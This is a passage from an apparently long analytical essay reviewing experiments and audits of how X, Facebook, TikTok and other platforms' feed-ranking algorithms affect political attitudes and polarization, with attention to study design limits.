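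In the table, people who switched the algorithm on ended up close to those who had used it all along. The two groups differ in other ways, so the match may be a coincidence. But we would also expect a match if the algorithm has most of its effect in the first few weeks and that effect lasts.

### What X's algorithm promoted and demoted

Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts each of the two feeds would show them. 784 people ran it at the start and 599 at the end. A language model classified the posts, and human annotators checked samples of the classifications.

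| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |

The average post in the ranked feed had 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, as expected from engagement ranking. A comparison of each person's two feeds showed about three more conservative posts per hundred in the ranked one, and one more liberal post. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones by roughly two to one in both feeds, which isn't surprising in a sample that was 46% Democrats and 21% Republicans.

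The drop in news posts was far larger than the rise in conservative posts. The ranked feed had about 15 fewer posts from news organisations in every hundred, and the algorithm demoted liberal and conservative outlets alike. Because the switch changed all of these things at once, the experiment can't show whether people's opinions moved because they saw more conservative posts, more activists or fewer news posts.

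The algorithm promoted liberal and conservative activists by about 3 percentage points each. But people who switched it on followed a larger number of conservative activists than the comparison group did, and not a larger number of liberal ones. The direction of the effect therefore depended on both what the algorithm promoted and how users responded.

### Why an "off" experiment can miss an earlier effect

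Gauthier and colleagues think follows explain much of the difference between the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The ranked feed introduces people to accounts they didn't know about, and they follow some of them. A follow is an engagement signal, but unlike a like, it also adds the account's posts to the person's chronological feed, where they keep appearing even if the person later turns the algorithm off.

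The team could check part of this because 2,387 participants shared which accounts they followed. Switching the algorithm on increased follows of conservative accounts by 0.17 SD and of conservative activists by 0.18 SD. Switching it off changed neither. The browser extension also recorded what people's chronological feeds would have contained, whichever feed they were using. The share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for those who had never switched. There was no such difference before the experiment.

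Suppose a woman follows 40 accounts, none of them run by a political activist. Over a year with a ranked feed, she follows ten activists it shows her and becomes more conservative. Researchers then assign her to a chronological feed. If all 50 accounts post equally often, one in five of the posts she sees still comes from an activist. If the researchers compare her with a similar user who kept the ranked feed, they will find little difference, because both changed before the experiment began.

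The same point can be put in numbers. Let e be the effect that the algorithm has already had on someone's opinions, and let f be the fraction of it that fades during the experiment:

effect measured by switching on = e

effect measured by switching off = −f × e

If the algorithm's effect, e, is 0.12 SD and a tenth of it fades within three months, an experiment that turns the algorithm off has to detect a change of 0.012 SD. The large experiment on like-minded sources could detect a change in affective polarization only if it was at least 0.019 SD. An experiment of that size could therefore miss a real effect of the algorithm.

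The Meta results are therefore good evidence that a few months without the usual ranking does not undo whatever effects the ranking had already had, but much weaker evidence that it had none. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, and they said that an increase might have a larger effect. They also said that their design could not capture the effects of earlier Facebook use, but when they checked, they found no sign that the results depended on how long people had been on Facebook.

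Experiments in which people leave a platform fit the explanation reasonably well, since leaving also cuts off the followed accounts. In one such study, deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Another study, of 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, had some participants deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. Deactivation appeared to lower self-reported support for Trump, although the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance. But people who leave also stop seeing their friends' posts and have more free time, so these studies can't isolate the effect of followed accounts.

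The weakest part of the explanation is that nobody in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again. One group turned it on and followed new accounts, while a different group, already used to the algorithm, turned it off and kept following the accounts it had. Timothy Graham, a media researcher at Queensland University of Technology, wrote that the new follows "endured even after switching back to the chronological feed", which is a natural inference but not something the experiment observed. A direct test would need a group that used the ranked feed for seven weeks, switched it off for another seven, and then answered a third survey.

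The two groups could also have reacted differently because they differed from the start. Those who began on the chronological feed were slightly older and more likely to be white, to have a degree and to use X for news. When Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to resemble the other on characteristics like these, the asymmetry remained. They could not adjust for traits they hadn't measured, such as a desire for control, which might lead someone both to choose the chronological feed and to react more strongly when it changed.

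The ranked feed was the default, so people on the chronological feed had opted out of it, and many had presumably used it first. If early exposure has a lasting effect, some of them had already experienced it, and the experiment measured only what a second exposure added. If the first effect had worn off, that would count against the explanation that the effect lasts.

### Effects that reach both groups

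An experiment that switches individual users' feeds cannot detect an effect that also reaches the comparison group. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranking which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what everyone can see. If politicians write angrier posts because angry posts get more replies, those posts appear in chronological feeds too. If this made all users 0.2 SD more hostile to the other party, both groups in an experiment would shift by the same amount, and the measured effect would be zero.

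*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomised trials suit outcomes that arise separately in each person, whereas societal polarization emerges from people influencing one another. Guess and his colleagues recognised a related problem in their own experiment, where participants with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose feeds Facebook was ranking. The Meta and X results are therefore not evidence for or against such society-wide effects, though this doesn't show that the effects exist.

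The choice of survey questions may also matter. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election?* describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the algorithm had no effect on general measures of well-being. It recommended asking people about specific experiences instead. Similarly, in the X results, opinions on current events changed while party loyalty didn't. Some of the difference between the Meta and X results could therefore come from what the researchers asked. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Nyhan and colleagues also measured positions on issues and found no change.

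### How far the X result reaches

The effect of switching the algorithm on was measured only in the 24% of participants who had chosen the chronological feed, all of them fairly active users. It can't be multiplied by the number of people on X, because most users already had the ranked feed and any effect on their opinions had happened before the experiment began. The estimates are also imprecise. The true effect on the combined index could plausibly be anywhere from a third to nearly twice the reported 0.12 SD.

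Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people while they were still on their assigned feeds, so the study could not show how long the new opinions would last. The results also may not apply to X today. Kevin Munger argues in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that knowledge from one-off field experiments goes out of date quickly because the platforms keep changing. The ranking code that X published in 2026 relies on a model adapted from Grok-1, which came out after the experiment.

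It is unclear whether anyone intended the shift. The experiment took place after Musk bought the company but about a year before he endorsed Trump, and an earlier audit had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content under its previous owners. Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, thinks the effect is probably a by-product of ranking for attention. He says in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the most engaging political content in that setting was conservative, and that another country's might lean the other way. The large gap in likes between the two feeds is consistent with his view. But an owner who deliberately favoured one side could produce the same pattern in users' feeds and opinions, so distinguishing between these explanations would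 require evidence of why the company chose its ranking rules.

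## Experiments that replace the ranking with another

The experiments on Meta's platforms and on X compared feeds that the companies had built for their own reasons. Other researchers have written their own rankings to move people in a chosen direction, then measured whether they moved that way. These experiments come closest to deliberate steering, although their aim was usually to make people less hostile to the opposing political party.

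### Reordering a feed without the platform's help

When someone opens X in a web browser, the page requests a batch of posts from X's servers and displays them in the order they arrive. A browser extension, a small program that people add to their browser, can catch the batch before the page displays it. The extension sends the posts to the researchers' server, which uses a language model to label them and returns them in a new order. Researchers can do this without the platform's consent, though they need the user's. Beckwith compares this kind of extension to an ad blocker in *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes*.

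Reordering a feed takes a second or more, and the delay alone could change people's behaviour. Researchers therefore pass the comparison group's posts through the same server and return them in their original order after the same delay.

A browser extension can rearrange only the posts it has intercepted, typically the first 50 or so, unless the researchers add others from elsewhere. It also has no effect on the phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

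### Ten days of more or less hostility

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to change how many hostile political posts people saw on X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The team counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Such posts made up about 11% of what participants saw before the intervention.

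The team ran two parallel experiments, each with its own comparison group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed, where people could still reach them by scrolling. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted hostile posts, taken from other participants' feeds, that matched the participant's own politics. Both experiments lasted ten days, and the extension did not change anyone's feed for the first three.

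Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), both in short questions that the extension placed in their feeds and in a survey the day after the experiment. The in-feed questions also covered emotions. The table shows differences from the comparison groups.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | down 91% | up 23% |
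| Warmth towards the other party, day after | +2.1 (0.2 to 4.1) | −2.5 (−4.8 to −0.2) |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.2 | −2.6 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.1 | +5.1 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.7 | +4.4 |

The 95% confidence intervals for the day-after results, in brackets, only just exclude zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are stronger evidence, because if hostile posts had no effect, two separate experiments would both give significant results in the predicted directions only about once in 1,600 tries.

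A 23% increase in hostile posts had about as large an effect as a 91% decrease. Hostile posts from a person's own side may be especially influential, or the first few hostile posts may account for most of the effect. The estimates are also too imprecise to rule out that the true effects differ in size. In any case, we can't assume that doubling the change in a feed would double the change in feelings.

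Participants knew that the researchers would alter their feeds, but not in which direction, and 74% said afterwards that they had noticed no impact on their experience. One of the researchers, Chenyan Jia, told Northeastern University that users basically couldn't notice the reranking. This makes it less likely that people gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted. It also means that, although people had consented to the method, its details were hidden from them.

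*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), the version published in Science, reports no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans. The experiment made people more or less hostile, which is different from moving them left or right, so it provides no evidence about whether reordering posts could win votes for a party.

Piccardi and colleagues compare their effects to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. That rise persisted, but the team measured feelings no later than the day after the experiment ended. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by the final survey, which asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media that week. The team also recruited only Democrats and Republicans and excluded the quarter or so of applicants whose feeds were less than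 5% political, so the average user of X would have fewer hostile posts to lose.

### Five rankings on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger and longer experiment. They invited other researchers to propose rankings that might improve relations between political opponents, chose three with the help of a panel of judges, and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, an extension applied the rankings to Facebook, Reddit and X for 9,386 people in the United States. Among those who kept the extension, the software assigned 2,729 to a comparison group with the platforms' usual rankings and about 1,300 to 1,450 to each of the five alternatives.

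**Uprank Bridging** reordered posts and comments using classifiers from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. It scored each item by averaging its ratings for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. It moved the average item by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

**Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** used the same six ratings but subtracted points for qualities such as fearmongering, stereotyping, moral outrage, insults and threats.

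**Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of a person's feed with posts that didn't fit the usual image of either party, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician. It also used each person's survey answers to find posts they would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, and the reverse.

**Diverse Approval** replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model rated as likely to be valuable, interesting and engaging to both the average Republican and the average Democrat. The team did not systematically check the model's ratings against those of real partisans.

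**Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets, half of them moderate and the rest weighted evenly between left and right. The stories matched topics in each person's earlier feed and made up no more than 15% of the posts that person saw in a day.

The main outcome was an index of affective polarization, which combined the usual gap in warmth toward each party with the gap in how comfortable people were having friends from each. The user-experience index covered whether people had learned something useful, made a meaningful connection, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world.

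| Ranking | Affective polarization (SD) | User experience (SD) | Time on X (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042† | −0.016 | +0.48† |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | +0.36† |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51† |
| Add News | −0.044† | −0.068† | +0.19 |

† Statistically significant at the 5% level.

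### A small fall in polarization

In an analysis the team had planned in advance, the five rankings together reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.004 to 0.05. If half of a group started below a given level of polarization, a shift of that size would raise the share to about 51%. On the warmth scale, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, but that result on its own was significant only at the 10% level.

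About half of the narrowing came from people feeling warmer towards the other party and the rest from people feeling cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant separately. The team compares the 1.5 degrees with the 2.1 degrees found by Piccardi and colleagues, but the latter measured only warmth towards the other party. The comparable figure here would be about half of the 1.5 degrees, or less than one degree.

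Only "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" individually reduced polarization by a statistically significant amount. Neither result would remain significant under the simplest correction for running five tests, which requires a p-value below 0.01. The data also can't show that these two rankings worked better than the others, as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* acknowledges. All five estimates point towards less polarization, which is some reason to think several kinds of ranking can reduce it slightly.

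Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on most of the other outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence and beliefs about how much violence opponents would support. Even Add News, which was designed to teach people about current events, did not improve their knowledge of the news. Trust in other people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers also put weekly questions in people's feeds and detected no effects, but few people answered them.

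User experience got slightly worse across the five rankings, by 0.038 SD, the clearest survey result. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. The team suggests this may be because news can be depressing and both rankings showed posts from accounts people hadn't chosen to follow. The team also had little chance to test the rankings on users beforehand. A company might find this decline harder to accept than a small change in time spent, because dissatisfied users can leave.

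### Time on the platform

Platforms may be unlikely to use a ranking that reduces hostility if it also drives people away. Stray and colleagues report that their rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, but increased time on X by 0.32 minutes. The increase on X was around 11%, because participants averaged only about three minutes a day there through a desktop browser.

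Those figures are supposed to cover all five rankings, but they nearly match those for the two bridging rankings alone. This is likely because the analysis compared people only with others who had the same starting date. It gave most of the comparison group the September date of the bridging rankings, so the other three rankings, which started in October, had few people to be compared with. A simple average of the five separate estimates for X is an increase of 0.13 minutes, less than half the published figure. Diverse Approval reduced time on X by half a minute.

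It is still surprising that some rankings increased time spent on X, because we would expect X's own ranking to hold people's attention better. The team doesn't know why this happened. X may not have been optimising for time at that point, since the formula it released in 2023 apparently left out viewing time. On Facebook, four of the five rankings reduced time spent, as we would expect from changing a system already tuned for engagement.

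The earlier experiment on X may also have reduced engagement. In their 2024 version, Piccardi and colleagues found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. But The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in the published version people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. The evidence suggests that reducing hostility lowers a platform's engagement slightly or not at all.

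### Slanted video recommendations

A purpose-built website gives researchers more control than an extension does, because they choose everything people can watch. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people in total. The videos were about gun control or the minimum wage, and the recommendations came from an edited version of YouTube's actual recommendation network.

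In the first three experiments, each person started with one video and chose each later one from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in total. A "balanced" system recommended two videos from each side of the issue, while a "slanted" one recommended three from the same side as the video just watched and one from the other. If people had chosen at random, they would have stayed on the same side half the time with the balanced system and three quarters of the time with the slanted one. Participants answered questions about their opinions a week before watching and again afterward.

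The slanted system changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed on the site, but it did not substantially change their views on the issue, their hostility to the other party or their trust in the media. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" theory, which holds that recommendations become more extreme over time and make viewers more extreme as well. Participants watched a series of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. The series that became more extreme also had little effect on attitudes.

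The first video did influence people with moderate views, which suggests that the survey questions could detect persuasion. But a session lasted only 15 to 30 minutes, and Liu and colleagues emphasise that the experiment could not reveal the effects of months of watching or effects on a small, susceptible group. The videos people chose during a session also did not train the recommender, so the experiment tested one fixed set of recommendations rather than the full feedback loop.

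These results resemble the Facebook experiment that reduced posts from like-minded sources and found no effect on attitudes. Both experiments changed which political side people heard from, while Piccardi and colleagues changed how hostile the posts were. Hostility may therefore affect feelings about the other party more than slant does. Facebook's chronological feed is some evidence against this, because it also contained fewer uncivil posts but did not reduce polarization. The experiments also differed in length, platform and survey questions, and nobody has varied slant and hostility separately in the same feed.

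### Phones, untreated friends and people who drop out

Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge had to report doing at least 30% of their social media browsing on a computer, so some may have seen the altered feed for less than a third of their time on social media. The extension recorded an average of only about eight and a half minutes a day across the three platforms. If the usual feeds on people's phones worked against the new rankings, the experiment would underestimate what those rankings could do.

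As in the Meta and X experiments, participants' friends kept their usual feeds, and creators had no reason to adapt to a ranking that only a few thousand users saw. The experiment therefore does not measure any extra benefit from friends and creators posting less hostile material.

The team contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit participants. Of the 17,095 who installed the extension, 9,386 stayed for a week and qualified for the sample, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January. Stray and colleagues found that people dropped out at similar rates with every ranking, so the comparison between groups is probably fair. But the results describe people willing to keep the extension in their browser for months.

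Dropout also affects what the "six months" in the paper's description means. The estimate of polarization combines the January survey with one from the week before the November election, which more people answered. At the time of the November survey, three of the rankings had been running for about a month on X and Reddit and for as little as eight days on Facebook. The earliest rankings had been running for only about four months by the January survey. The result therefore averages over several weeks to four months of exposure. Nobody was surveyed after the extension was gone, so the study can't show whether the change outlasted the ranking.

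### Would a whole platform see a larger effect?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge gives three reasons to expect larger effects if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone: the ranking would reach phones, less polarized users would share less polarizing material, and creators would adjust to the new incentives. It adds that one-off attempts to reduce polarization, such as a conversation or an advertisement, have larger initial effects (5.4 points on average) that wear off, whereas an algorithm can run indefinitely.

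The argument is plausible but untested. The point about phones is the simplest, since it assumes only that more exposure has more effect, though the results from X suggest that the effect may not grow in proportion. The other two points depend on how millions of people would respond to one another. Some creators might learn to write posts that a classifier rates as compassionate but that are just as divisive. Users who disliked the feed might move to another app, as some did when Facebook gave them a chronological one. Either response would make the platform-wide effect smaller.

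The same reasoning applies to rankings that increase hostility. If friends and creators amplify a change in one direction, they could also amplify the opposite change. The experiment that added hostile posts would then underestimate the effect a platform's owner could have, but no experiment has measured this either.

Bluesky, an open social network similar to X, lets outsiders build feeds that its users can choose, so researchers can supply the ranking directly instead of intercepting it. In *Open Platform Field Experiments*, Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) argue that this access lets independent researchers change parts of a working platform that only the company can change on a closed one.

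In an experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), William Brady and his colleagues randomly assigned 2,000 Bluesky users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement, one was chronological, and one reduced the influence of extreme users to be more representative. The representative feed cut exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. According to Kellogg Insight, people with the engagement-based feed judged social norms less accurately and overestimated how hostile partisans were. A feed can thus give people a false picture of their opponents, which is different from making them dislike those opponents more.

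Several members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are now building similar feeds for Bluesky users. If individuals used these feeds, most of their friends would still have other ones. To test the claim about whole platforms, researchers would have to assign entire communities to different rankings and compare them, preferably for long enough that people could adapt what they post.

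## Audits of what platforms amplify

An audit records what a platform shows people without changing their feeds, unlike the experiments in the last two sections. Auditors can study companies that would never agree to an experiment, and they sometimes find a bias that the company hasn't disclosed or doesn't know about.

### How audits work

Researchers run audit accounts, often called sock puppets, to record what a platform recommends. They first train each account so that the platform associates it with a set of interests. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) created 25 accounts that posed as users in their early twenties, trained them on left- or right-leaning election material, and checked whether TikTok's recommendations had shifted to match. TikTok videos play as soon as they load, so looking at the recommendations could have trained the accounts further.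 The study therefore collected the recommendations in a way that did not register as watching.

Researchers can use audit accounts to hold everything constant except the factor they want to test, but most of these accounts follow a script, unlike real users. Other researchers therefore ask volunteers to donate data, usually through a browser extension that records their feeds. Donated data reflect real behaviour, but left-wing and right-wing volunteers also differ in whom they follow and what they click, so differences between their feeds may not come from how the platform treats their politics.

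A comparison of each person's ranked feed with their own chronological feed avoids much of this problem, because both feeds belong to the same person at the same moment. The usual measure is

amplification = (share of the ranked feed ÷ share of the chronological feed) − 1

If posts by right-wing politicians make up 3% of someone's ranked feed and 2% of the chronological one, the amplification is 50%. But the chronological baseline is itself skewed. It favours accounts that post often, and it includes accounts that people followed because the ranked feed showed them, as happened in the experiment on X. An account that the algorithm promoted heavily last year might show little amplification now, because many of the people who found it that way already follow it.

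None of these methods can show by itself that a feed changed anyone's beliefs. Audit accounts have no beliefs to change, and if a volunteer with right-wing views has a right-leaning feed, the views may have produced the feed.

### Political amplification on Twitter and X

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random group of users, with nearly two million daily active accounts, on chronological feeds. Ferenc Huszár and his colleagues used this group in *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (2022) to study how ranking affected the reach of posts by elected politicians in seven countries. In six of them, the ranking amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left. In the United States, it also favoured right-leaning news sources. They found no evidence that it amplified the far left or far right more than moderates.

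Random assignment shows that the ranking caused the difference in reach, but not why the ranking favoured the right. Conservative politicians' posts may have drawn more replies, for instance, in which case an algorithm with no political rule would still have promoted them.

An average across all users can also hide differences between them. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, used data donated by Twitter users. For 51 far-left participants, the ranking amplified posts from far-left accounts they followed by about 22% (95% confidence interval: 5% to 43%). They estimated an 11% reduction for right-leaning accounts, but the interval ran from −33% to +12%, so they could not tell whether the ranking had demoted those accounts.

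Several audits have examined X since Musk bought it. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2025) used 120 audit accounts during the 2024 presidential election and found that right-leaning accounts benefited most when X showed people posts from accounts they didn't follow. A much larger audit, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026), covered the weeks just after the vote with 1,120 accounts, each operated by a language model. The researchers wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey of political types, and gave each persona to 80 accounts. The model read every post and chose, in character, whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or move on.

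Over 24 days, the accounts received more than 200,000 posts. The ranked feed contained more toxic, polarizing, political and right-leaning posts than the chronological feed. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts, and it showed fewer of them to right-leaning personas.

The design also let the team ask whether X treats people differently because of who they appear to be. Let π be a persona's way of behaving, and let Y be some feature of the feed, such as the share of toxic posts. The effect of changing the account's apparent age from s₀ to s₁ is

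Δ = E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π]

Because π is the same in both terms, the difference can't come from older users clicking on different things. Changes in age, gender and location had almost no effect on average. For individual personas, significant effects appeared about twice as often as expected by chance, which suggests that some are real but roughly half may be due to chance.

A language model may not behave like the person it imitates. These accounts also never replied to anything, although X gives replies a high weight. If some people's feeds fill with hostile posts because they argue with opponents, an audit using these accounts would not detect that effect.

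Before Germany's 2025 election, *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025) compared how often X's default feed showed posts by 436 politicians. The far-right AfD appeared more often than any other party. Among the hundred users who appeared most often, 48% of appearances came from AfD members or from supporters of the party, far-right ideology or conspiracy theories. The paper suggests that AfD posts may attract more likes and retweets from real users, or that bots may supply some of them. An owner's preference, real enthusiasm and fake engagement could all produce the same feed, so auditors who record only the feed can't tell which of these caused it.

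### Whether people want what the ranking picks

A ranking that amplifies angry posts may only be showing people what they like. A user who follows fifty accounts can't choose to see only the angry posts from them, so the algorithm might be sorting posts as the user would have.

For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten posts from each person's ranked feed and the ten newest posts from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets shuffled together and said, for each post, what emotions it expressed, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

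The posts the algorithm picked were more emotional, more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents than those in the chronological feed, and readers said they felt worse about the other side after seeing them. Readers also reported feeling angrier, sadder, more anxious and happier. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked posts to increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, on the theory that a company wants its users to come back. Readers did not prefer the political posts the algorithm selected to those in the chronological feed.

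The team also built a third feed for each person from the collected posts that the person said they most wanted to see. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-based feed, but it may also have contained more posts that agreed with the reader's views. The comparison involved only about twenty posts per person, and people's feelings about a post they have just read may not last.

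In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked at broader values. In September and October 2024, 715 American X users installed an extension that recorded their feeds and filled in a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security. A language model identified which values each post expressed. The researchers compared each person's ranking of the values with other rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

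People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30. From those accounts' posts, X's algorithm tended to promote the ones that expressed other values, and the correlation fell to −0.15. It favoured posts about obeying rules, security and tradition, and demoted posts about caring and protecting nature. The gap was much larger for Democrats:

| Match with the person's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
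|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the person liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts the person reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts the person replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a second sample, the figure for promoted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the gap. People like and repost what they agree with, but sometimes reply to what they can't stand. If the algorithm counts those replies as a strong sign of interest, it shows people more of the same kind of post, which draws more replies, as in the example of the harbour photograph and the political jibe.

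But the evidence for that mechanism is thin. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded interactions. The labelled data contained 961 interactions by 149 people, so if the same percentage applies there, the last row of the table is based on about 65 replies. The study was also observational. Ziv Epstein said in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (Gault, 2026) that X might have more right-wing content, or that Democrats might be more willing to engage with posts they disagree with. The paper says an experiment is still needed to test whether replies cause the pattern.

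X had published newer ranking code by the time these results came out in August 2026. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company had since cut this kind of content by a factor of ten, according to 凤凰网's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026), a Chinese summary of Engadget's reporting. Researchers could check this claim with a new audit, without X's help.

### TikTok before the 2024 election

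TikTok has no chronological feed that works as a baseline for its main one, so auditors compare TikTok accounts with one another. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues created 21 new accounts every week for 27 weeks, from the end of April until just after the election. Each week, nine accounts first watched up to 400 Democratic-aligned videos, and nine watched up to 400 Republican-aligned ones. These 18 accounts were split evenly between New York, Texas and Georgia. The other three, all in Georgia, watched nothing beforehand.

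Each account then spent six days watching TikTok's recommendations, ten videos at a time, with an hour's break between batches to avoid looking like a bot. TikTok still detected some accounts, and internet failures stopped others. The team kept 323 of the 567 runs and compared matched pairs of Democratic and Republican accounts over the same number of videos. They used a vote among three language models to classify the politics of each video that had an English transcript, about a quarter of the videos the accounts saw.

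On TikTok, Republican accounts received about 11.8% more videos that matched their side than Democratic accounts did, while Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. Nearly 27% of the recommendations of Donald Trump's own videos to these accounts went to Democratic ones, but only 15% of the recommendations of Kamala Harris's videos went to Republican ones. Most of the skew came from videos attacking a party, and those attacking Democrats were the most likely to be recommended to the opposing side.

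Popularity alone did not account for this result. Ibrahim and colleagues calculated what the accounts would have seen if TikTok had chosen videos in proportion to their likes, comments, shares, plays or followers, or some combination of these. All 48 versions they tried predicted a much smaller gap between Republican and Democratic videos than the actual one of about 20 percentage points, and most predicted a gap in the Democrats' favour. Another possible explanation was that Democrats engage with Republican videos more than Republicans engage with Democratic ones, but comments on the videos did not show this.

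These controls account well for public popularity, but not for signals only TikTok sees, the most important of which is probably watch time. The team calculated that a hidden signal would have to favour Republican videos 9.4 times as strongly as comments, likes, plays and shares together, and considered this unlikely. I am less reassured, because the four public measures together explained only 5.7% of the gap, so 9.4 times their difference may not be very large. People might well watch an attack video to the end without liking it.

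The accounts' behaviour may also have affected the results. During the six days of recommendations, they watched the videos TikTok gave them, whereas a committed Democrat might swipe past a video attacking Harris within a second. TikTok could have treated the longer viewing as a sign of interest, which would make cross-party videos more common than in real feeds. This doesn't obviously explain why Democratic accounts received more of them.

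The audit therefore gives good evidence that similar-looking accounts received unequal treatment, but much weaker evidence about the cause. It also doesn't show an effect on votes, because it studied test accounts rather than voters. The paper notes that young voters moved towards Trump in 2024, but that shift could have had many causes.

### Elon Musk's posts in July 2024

Some auditors look for a sudden change in how a platform treats one account. Musk endorsed Trump soon after a gunman shot at Trump on 13 July 2024. Graham and Andrejevic, two Australian media researchers, examined how engagement with Musk's posts changed around that date. The Independent reports that they compared his posts with more than 56,000 posts from selected Democrat-leaning and Republican-leaning accounts.

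The two researchers looked for a structural break, a point where a series of numbers jumps to a new level instead of moving there gradually, and found one around 13 July. According to Graham's later summary, views of Musk's posts rose by 138%, retweets by 238% and likes by 186%, far more than for the other accounts. Right-leaning accounts also gained visibility compared with progressive ones. The researchers suggested that X might have changed its algorithm in Musk's favour. This is plausible because earlier versions of the code reportedly favoured his posts by name.

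But the break falls on the same day as the assassination attempt on Trump. Interest in the election surged, Musk drew attention by endorsing Trump, and the endorsement may have attracted many Trump supporters who then shared Musk's posts. Any of these could have caused a jump without a change to the code. The other accounts in the study help rule out a general rise in political interest, but not the attention Musk drew, because none of their owners had just become Trump's best-known backer.

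If views of Musk's posts rose to 2.38 times their earlier level and retweets to 3.38 times, then retweets per view rose by about 42%. Likes per view rose by about 20%. Showing his posts to a wider, less interested public would normally lower both ratios. The increase suggests that the people who saw his posts had become more enthusiastic, which fits a reaction to the news better than an indiscriminate boost by the algorithm. It doesn't rule out a boost aimed at sympathetic users, and greater enthusiasm would also have led the algorithm to show the posts more widely.

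The study was a technical report posted online before peer review. It relied on public counts, which reflect both what X showed people and how they responded. Audit accounts already running in early July, with fixed follows and behaviour, could have separated the two. If Musk's posts had risen sharply in those accounts' feeds while equally popular posts by others had not, a change in the code would be by far the most likely explanation. X's internal records could show directly whether the code changed.

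### How rewards change what people post

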